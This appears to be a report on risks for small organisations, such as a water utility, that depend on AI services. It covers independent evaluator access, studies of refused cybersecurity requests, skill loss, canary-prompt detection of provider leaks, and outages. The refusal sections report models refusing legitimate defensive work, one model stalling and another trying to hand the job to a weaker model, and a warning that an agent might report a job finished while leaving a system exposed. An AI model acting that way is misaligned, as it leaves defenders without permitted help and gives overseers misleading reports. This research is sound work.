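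Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, can sometimes connect patterns of internal activity with particular concepts or behaviours, but few people have the skills to do this. OpenAI has full access to its own models, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it has brought in the interpretability company Goodfire to analyse their internals. If OpenAI needs specialists to understand its own models, a three-person security team will also need them to understand a model it has downloaded.

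Experts may also still disagree when they have more access. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR had unusually deep access, but reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

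### What providers disclose, and to whom

Customers who cannot inspect a model can read what its developer publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores developers on these disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, gives OpenAI a score of zero for explaining how it acquired training data. OpenAI had named three sources of data for its o3 and o4-mini models: public information on the internet, material from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers supplied or generated. A customer can learn almost nothing from this list about whether the model was trained on the control software in a pumping station.

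Outside evaluators now see much more than the public does. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond queries and limited documentation. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it knows itself. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes their access to internal tools as similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

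Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories it defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the company's examples: customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

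Under these terms, METR could freely publish the highest-level conclusions about risk from its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing but have to take the central reasoning on trust.

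OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce can request more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves Transluce's individual staff members. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public version can cover only released models.

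Apollo's team of six will stay at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access.

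| | Ordinary customer | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Inputs and outputs | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams have | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected internal tests and transcripts | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Duration | The life of the contract | Ongoing | Six weeks | Four months |
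| Limits on publication | Depend on the contract | Redactions in predefined categories | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using staff conversations |
| Right to say that redactions matter | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Could one expert auditor inspect for everyone?

A three-person team at a water utility will never work inside Anthropic's offices, and no provider could accommodate thousands of such teams, but one expert auditor could examine a model once on behalf of all its customers. Regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, a precedent Anthropic itself has cited. A single body can also examine several competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal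 models.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the banking comparison. He argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

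Current evaluators look mainly for signs that a model might deceive or work against its developer. The utility wants to know which version of the model answered at 2:10 a.m., whether a classifier had changed that week and who had opened the utility's stored prompts. An auditor could answer these questions from the provider's change records and access logs, without advances in interpretability. Where law or contract gives customers a right to audit, a group of utilities could jointly appoint an auditor.

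Such an auditor could not judge the whole system at each customer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that the software around a model can change the results so much that a weaker model outperforms a stronger one, EconoTimes reported. Even with a good report on the model, the utility would therefore have to use its own alerts to test whether its application gives the model the right log entries and whether the standing instructions make sense.

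An auditor whose reports take weeks also cannot help a duty officer who has an hour, unless the provider has agreed in advance to answer urgent questions. Relying on one auditor recreates the problem of shared failures, because a fault it misses goes unnoticed by every customer that has stopped checking for itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public money would make an auditor less dependent on the companies it examines, but they could still withdraw its access unless it had a legal right of entry.

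## Experiments on refused security requests and on staff skills

The water utility cannot learn from an auditor's report whether the model will help during a real attack, or whether the team could still do the work if the model refused. Researchers have studied both questions, but with students, programmers and doctors rather than utility staff.

### Requests from a cyber defence competition

In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems while professional attackers try to break in. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 requests from the competition and the replies of three models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. Every request came from an authorised defender, so the paper counts every refusal as a mistake.

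The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. By task, the refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no requests to analyse logs. The utility's application mostly sends log entries, but an alert that includes a script looks more like malware analysis. The model may therefore sort routine alerts but refuse the few most important ones.

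Campbell and colleagues tested whether refusals were set off by eleven terms that attackers and defenders both use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of these terms and 11.2% of the rest. However, these percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained any of the terms, so roughly seven in eight refusals had some other cause. Given one refused request and one answered request, a statistical model that compared the overall meaning of requests picked the refused one 83% of the time, against 57% for a model that used only the presence of an attack term or a claim of authorisation. The utility could therefore remove every attack term from its prompts and still get most of the refusals.

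Stating that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defending side, and 11.6% of requests without them. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them.

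Another possibility is that students mentioned their authorisation mostly when they asked for something that looked dangerous. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, which a model might refuse however the request was worded. The list of authorisation phrases also includes "pentest", short for "penetration test", an authorised attempt to break in, and "defender", which is part of the name of Microsoft's antivirus program. Students could use either word without claiming to have permission.

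To separate the effect of the wording from that of the task, Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused requests without the authorisation phrases. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the phrases themselves matter, but the difference is only about ten requests. Models also vary in their answers, so some refused requests might have succeeded if resent unchanged, and they do not report trying that. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both an attack term and a claim of authorisation, appears to come from five refusals out of ten.

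The method of counting refusals is a bigger weakness. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "against my guidelines". Three of the researchers read 200 replies, of which the program had marked 100 as refusals, and counted 70 refusals. The reported agreement of 80% implies that they rejected 35 of the program's 100 refusals and found five that it had missed. One of the program's phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful reply about a suspicious script could easily contain, so the measured refusal rate for malware analysis may be too high.

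The models also date from 2024, and each conversation was one request and one reply. A student who got a refusal could have rephrased the request. The utility's application sends alerts automatically and can rephrase them only if someone has programmed it to. Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent in this position might leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished the job. They also describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they give no result, so the study does not show that refusals lowered any team's score.

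### Judging a request by its content

Campbell and colleagues want models to take a user's intent and authorisation into account. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that a model usually cannot work out intent from a request, because attackers lie about it. They gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their introductory text. Both asked for the same actions, including copying files that might hold passwords and deleting the activity logs. All three models refused one request and carried out the other.

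Their alternative is to ignore the stated purpose and rate the technical content in five ways:

- how much of an attack the model would be carrying out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much the answer could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users make such requests

A provider then combines the ratings into a rule. The strictest example rule allows a request only if the potential harm is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate.

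Under that rule, the utility would probably get an answer if it asked what the script on the pump workstation does. The explanation could help the team stop an intruder and would be of little use to an attacker. The team might then ask for a working exploit to check whether other workstations have the same weakness. This would also help the defence, but the model would be doing the main technical work of an attack, so a strict rule might block the request.

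Linder and colleagues show why existing lists of attack techniques are too coarse for this purpose. They compare a request for help making a program start automatically on a Cisco network device with the same request for a Windows computer. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods, puts both in the same category. But the experts who helped develop the framework rated the Cisco request as riskier, more difficult and less common in legitimate work.

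The framework is a method for writing rules, and applying it to live traffic would require software that can assign the ratings. Even the experts sometimes disagreed, for example about how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. An attacker can also split an operation into small requests that each look harmless. To catch this, a provider has to examine a customer's requests together, which means keeping more of the customer's data. Reducing mistaken refusals could therefore leave more of the utility's data exposed.

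The two proposals are compatible if the provider verifies authorisation outside the conversation, as trusted access programmes try to do. Checking the customer's identity provides stronger evidence than a claim of authorisation, which anyone can type into a prompt.

### Refusals by models released in 2026

Providers have changed their safeguards substantially since 2024. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic describes a two-stage filter. A small program monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to another AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic intends the filter to cover work that could serve either attack or defence, so some refusals that Campbell and colleagues would count as mistakes are deliberate.

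Anthropic's own tests suggest that what its models refuse changes from one release to the next. On security-related coding tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. With Opus 5, the company also stopped blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code. A customer that changes models can therefore gain or lose help with a particular task, even if the new model is better in every other way.

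Refusal rates also depend heavily on the choice of test questions. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that the model refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's own test, about a fiftieth of the rate in the student competition. Cybersecurity was one of the areas where most of these refusals occurred, so a security team can meet refusals every week even when the average over many subjects is very low.

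Reports from practitioners are less systematic but more recent. *Open models open harnesses open security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a team that asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of its own open-source project. Both refused, one by stopping early and the other by trying to hand the work to a weaker model. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints that even verified professionals may get a full answer to a request one day, a shortened one another day and a refusal on a third. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained there that this matters because a researcher can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

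These complaints come from people with a reason to speak up, so they cannot show how common refusals are. But TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies to use several models and to host open-weight ones themselves.

Using several models helps only if they refuse different requests, and a biology test offers some evidence that they do. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* put the same research questions to 19 leading models, which refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. Refusal rates depended much more on the provider than on its country. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety-policy code, which suggests that the service a customer uses to reach a model may matter more than the model itself. If security requests follow the same pattern, a second provider could answer many requests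 that the first one blocks, contrary to the assumption that both would refuse the same script. The utility would need to choose that provider carefully, since three of the 19 models answered even the questions that a safe model should refuse.

### What programmers learned with an assistant

If every available model refuses, the team has to analyse the script itself. Whether it can do so depends partly on what its members learned while a model did most of the work.

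In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several operations at the same time. Half, chosen at random, got an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%. If the assistant had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when they check an AI's work. This is probably because programmers with the assistant got less practice, as they typically met one error while those without it met three.

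On average, the assistant did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But all 26 people who had it finished both tasks, while four of the other 26 ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
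|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The experiment does not prove that staff should ask for explanations instead of answers, though that may be good advice. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The highest score is also the average of just two people.

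Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task if they hand it to AI, but disputes the finding on speed. About half of the assistant's users retyped some or all of its code instead of pasting it, which took time and did not improve their scores. Goedecke calculates that the assistant's users were 25% faster if this group is excluded. He also objects that GPT-4o was already an old model.

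More importantly, Goedecke argues that people who work faster may learn more in total. Someone who learns only 75% as much from each task would catch up by completing a third more tasks. This could be true of programmers who still read and correct what the AI produces. It is less plausible for the utility's team, because the application archives most alerts before anyone reads them, and unread alerts give the team no practice.

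The experiment lasted about an hour and tested knowledge immediately afterwards, whereas people build professional skills over months or years. The participants also did not need to know Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents leave people less to do, but they did not test this.

### Whether experienced staff lose skills

The utility's team could already read alerts when it bought the application, so its members risk losing the skill rather than never learning it. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

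*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

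Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so other differences, such as fewer adenomas among the later patients or the change of season, may have affected the result. The review therefore treats it as an early signal.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

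| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Six doctors found fewer growths than before, five found more and two stayed about the same.

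Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI was gone, when they had had time to readjust to working without it, and suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

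The Norwegian trial also cannot rule out a moderate loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. They note that the doctors may have improved for other reasons over such a long period.

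The utility's situation is closer to the Polish one. If the model refuses to handle an alert at 2:10 a.m., a duty officer who has relied on it for months has to take over at once. The officer would not have a few weeks to practise and regain any lost skill.

Reading alerts also differs from examining a bowel, because a doctor who uses AI still looks at the whole screen and decides what to do about each mark, while the utility's staff do not see the alerts that the application archives. Their skills might therefore fade faster than the doctors' skills, but the colonoscopy studies cannot show by how much.

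### When AI help improves work or learning

Other experiments were more encouraging. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to build a simple web server, and those with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. The researchers, most of whom worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, also saw signs that the tool could help people enter the profession. Shen and Tamkin cite research on call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing in which less experienced or less skilled workers tended to gain most.

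This could give a three-person team more control. If a junior member can understand a suspicious script with the model's help, the utility no longer depends on its one expert being available. But the team keeps that control only as long as it has the service. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI worked like an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, who could no longer do the technical work once they lost access.

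AI help does not always leave people less capable without it. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) compared beginners who learned programming with and without an AI code generator. Those who had the generator completed more training tasks and made fewer mistakes. When both groups were then tested without it, they did as well as the others. A week later they scored slightly higher, though the difference could have been due to chance. They also had to modify code by hand during the training, which may be why they kept up.

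The contrast with Shen and Tamkin's result suggests that how people work with AI matters more than whether they use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports evidence consistent with this from Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. It followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised. Stronger signs went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite competitions. Some of the elite competitors whose practice had shifted most towards AI even did better where AI was banned. The study infers AI use from practice patterns and cannot prove that it caused either outcome, but it suggests that two people can produce the same work with AI and end up with very different skills.

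A manager who sees only the finished work therefore cannot tell which staff could do it without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Companies' usage data cover very large numbers of people but record only what they do with AI, so the data don't show what they could do without it. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups.

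### From one request or one person to an organisation

The chance that an investigation meets a refusal depends on how many requests it involves and whether refusals cluster, as well as on the refusal rate for single requests. Suppose the utility needs ten answers to work out what an intruder has done. If the model refused each request independently at the 12.2% rate from the student competition, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.878¹⁰, or about 73%. Campbell and colleagues found that refusals cluster among similar requests, so in practice some investigations would probably meet no refusals while others met several in a row.

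The damage then depends on what the team does next, so the same refusal rate can lead to different delays. The team may lose a minute if someone rephrases the question, or ten minutes if it already has an account with another provider. If neither works and nobody on duty can read the script, it may lose the whole hour it has to stop the intruder.

An organisation's skill can differ from the average of its employees' skills. One analyst who still reads alerts by hand may be enough to keep the utility safe, provided that person is on duty or can be reached. The organisation can also protect its skills by scheduling shifts without AI, or lose them suddenly when the analyst resigns. A quiz given to 52 programmers who worked separately would not measure any of these effects.

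Models may also refuse to help with the same tasks that staff have lost the skills to do themselves. In the student competition, the models refused malware analysis far more often than log analysis. Malware analysis is the harder task, and a small team rarely gets to practise it. Studies that measure refusals and lost skills separately could therefore underestimate how often a team faces a refusal it cannot work around.

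The utility could run an exercise to test how much it depends on the model. On randomly chosen nights, a contractor would plant harmless traces of an intrusion, and on half of those nights the application would return refusals instead of answers. The team would record how long the duty officer took to identify the intrusion and isolate the right workstation. If that usually took 20 minutes with the model and three hours without it, the utility would know that it needs the service during an attack. One exercise a month would give only six nights of each kind in a year, which is enough to detect a gap of this size, but several utilities would have to pool their results to detect a smaller one.

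## Measurements of AI services in use: leaks, outages and unannounced changes

Planted traces can test an outside company as well as an organisation's own staff. Dragos, which sells security products and services to power, water and other industrial companies, tested AI providers this way between July and November 2026. It sent about two million prompts, each containing unique bait, to widely used AI services. HD Moore, its chief research officer, published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Attackers had broken into three providers, and some of the leaked prompts carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to stop a provider from storing them.

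### How planted bait reveals a leak

Security researchers call this kind of bait a canary. The Dragos prompts contained web links that existed nowhere else and working keys to cloud accounts at AWS. The accounts were empty and logged every attempt to use them. Each key appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who tried it must have got it from that prompt. A customer therefore doesn't need the provider's help to learn something about who reads its prompts.

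When someone uses a leaked key, it shows which prompt the key came from, but not necessarily which company leaked it. A request may pass through a router, which forwards it to one of many hosting companies, and then through a reseller before it reaches a model, and every company along the way can read all of it. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Dragos mapped these chains. Each request contained an image link, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and when it did so. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests to trigger error messages. Each router wraps the next company's error message in its own, which exposes the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system that it could not identify.

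The source of the largest breach was easier to identify. Dragos had sent a couple of hundred keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, each key in a single request, and the attacker obtained all of them. A leak from Dragos's own computers would probably have exposed keys meant for other providers too.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived, though KBY Technologies notes that nobody has confirmed this. If Dragos is right, a no-retention setting could not have protected those requests, because it governs what the provider stores after processing them.

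### Break-ins, resellers and a lab that opened the links

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew they had been breached until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The attacker in the largest breach tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more secrets, and tried to create new users to keep access. The providers were handling real requests alongside the bait, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too, according to Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026).

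One attacker seems to have been inside two of the three providers, since a single rented server used keys from both almost at once. A customer that signs up with a second provider to protect itself against outages also gives that company its data, and in this case the same intruder could have read the data held by both providers.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. One online marketplace gives each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered cheap access to models and logged what customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into a server's login. Customers could end up on this marketplace without choosing it, because one router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

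An unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked as no data collection or Zero Data Retention, so the markings offered no visible protection. The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to US hosting companies that resell the lab's models. Large American companies also revisited links, and one was still doing so more than two months after a single request to its search service.

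An opened link is weaker evidence than a used password, because software can open links without anyone reading the prompt. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news digest, summarises an explanation of this kind that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, gave on 24 November. MiniMax stated that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including no-retention requests, stored them in a log and automatically visited some of them. It has turned this off for the routes it identified and deleted the links. It found no sign that anything else in the prompts or answers had reached third parties.

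One incident does suggest that a person was involved. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, someone posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link. It concludes that the person who posted the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, although a stored list of links would also explain the post.

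### What a silent canary does not prove

Three breaches are a minimum. A thief may copy a prompt and never try the key in it, or may recognise the bait and avoid it. If an attacker tries each stolen key with probability q, and n of the stolen prompts contain one, the chance of at least one alarm is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1, ten stolen keys give a 65% chance of an alarm and thirty give 96%. If the attacker wants network diagrams, not cloud accounts, q is close to zero, and even thousands of stolen keys would probably not set off an alarm.

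A canary key would also be unlikely to detect employees who read prompts as part of their job, because they have no reason to try it. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information.

The water utility could still add its own fake password to some alerts, for a decoy server that no employee uses, and treat any login attempt as a leak. The team would need to check that the fake password doesn't change how the model sorts the alerts, and limit who knows about the decoy so that a curious colleague doesn't set off a false alarm.

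### Incidents that providers confirmed

Dragos benefits when industrial companies worry about their suppliers, and it has not named the three breached providers, so outsiders cannot check its main finding directly. Other companies have confirmed parts of the wider problem. OpenRouter, a large router, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (OpenRouter, 2026) that it had removed three hosting companies after its own investigation. It also withdrew the no-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution, and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Neither company has said whether the three hosting companies OpenRouter removed are the three breached providers Dragos found.

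A German summary, *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), lists admissions by the hosting companies Together AI, Phala and Novita. A fourth, NEAR AI, published its own *Security Incident Report* (NEAR AI, 2026).

| Company | What happened | Period affected | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An outsider downloaded stored samples of customers' prompts | Mainly four days between 24 June and 14 July 2026 | 21 November |
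| Phala | An attacker took over a server and could read requests during processing | 21 October to 8 November 2026 | By 22 November |
| Novita | A routing fault sent more requests than intended to MiniMax's own service | Not stated | By 22 November |
| NEAR AI | An attacker took over a server and could have observed live requests | 8 November 2026 | 9 November |

The Together AI leak happened because an AI coding agent put an access token in a public code repository. The token gave access to a private store of prompts that the company had collected for testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the stolen samples included five decoy credentials from security researchers. Together AI was also one of the companies that passed the 2024 audit for altered models, so a provider that serves the model it advertises can still lose its customers'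 prompts.

The public notice came more than four months after the last of those four days. A customer that learns of a leak this late can still change its passwords, but the utility could not easily replace the pumps and controllers described in its prompts.

The intruder at NEAR AI could have observed customers' requests, including some in "confidential mode", which runs in the sealed processor areas that Cai and colleagues see as a promising way to verify a service. The incident shows that a customer has to ask what the sealed area covers and which software can still access the data, though it does not show that the hardware failed.

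Data can also leak from a company that the customer has never dealt with. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the second disclosed incident at the hosting company Fireworks AI. The breach exposed some chats between users and the AI assistant in the note-taking application Notion. The utility is in a similar position, because the seller of its alert-sorting application chooses where the prompts go.

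### Scanning AI companies from outside

Black Kite, which sells ratings of suppliers' security, looked for weaknesses that might allow leaks, rather than for past leaks as the Dragos study did. It found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at about 6,200 of 18,160 AI companies (34.2%), according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Scans of this kind examine what a company exposes to the internet. A server often reveals the name and version of its software, which the scanner looks up in public lists of known flaws. This works on thousands of companies without their permission, but it can overstate the risk, because a company may have repaired a flaw without changing the version number or blocked access to the vulnerable part. It can also understate the risk. Scans cannot detect internal servers, employees' access rights or an access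 token that an AI agent has published by mistake, so the leak at Together AI could have happened at a company with a perfect score.

The 34.2% figure also counts all companies equally, regardless of how many customers they have, and covers a much wider group than the few that host leading models. Without the same scan of comparable companies outside AI, nobody can tell whether the figure is unusually bad. Black Kite also gains business when customers distrust their suppliers. The utility could reasonably use such a scan to choose questions for its provider, such as how quickly it installs urgent updates, but not to estimate the chance of a leak.

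### How often services fail

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu et al., 2025) examines failures and recoveries at eight services from three providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude, but its failures took longer to resolve. Longer outages would be harder for the utility's duty officer to cover. Failures at both companies also followed strong weekly and monthly patterns, so the chance of an outage depends on when an alert arrives.

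Chu and colleagues also found that OpenAI kept failures from spreading between its services better than Anthropic did. A customer that plans to use a company's chat website when its programming interface fails should therefore check whether the two tend to fail together. Data on failures within one company cannot be used to estimate β in the earlier availability formula, because that formula concerns two competing providers.

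Studies from inside cloud companies explain more about causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in language-model services. Engineers also took a significantly different amount of time to bring incidents under control than they did in other cloud services. Organisations therefore cannot reliably use their experience of ordinary cloud outages to predict how long an AI outage will last.

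*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, day-to-day operation and the inference engine, the software that runs a model and manages incoming requests. People who sorted the incidents separately agreed closely, with a kappa of about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The list cannot show how often a typical customer loses service, but it helps to identify failures that two providers might share. For example, the attacker at NEAR AI used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source inference engine, so any other host running the same version might have had to shut down for repairs in the same week.

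Leaks can also cause outages. NEAR AI had to restore access to its service after the break-in. OpenRouter withdrew the no-retention label from 125 endpoints, which made them unavailable to applications that accepted only no-retention services. A customer with strict privacy settings therefore needs a substitute that meets the same settings.

Providers' status pages record the outages that providers declare, so their yearly percentages may not match one customer's experience. The utility could measure its own failure rate. If its application handles 300 alerts a day, it makes about 9,000 requests a month, and a failure rate of 0.5% would mean 45 requests without a usable answer. This count would include refusals, misconfigured credentials and faults in the application, which a provider's status page would normally leave out. The team should also record the time of each failure, because failures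 that are a nuisance when spread over a month could hide an intrusion if they all happened in one night.

### Changes that customers noticed first

A service can also keep answering while its answers get worse. In early August 2025, users began to complain about the quality of Claude's responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three separate infrastructure faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises them: the service sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and chose poorer responses more often than it should have.

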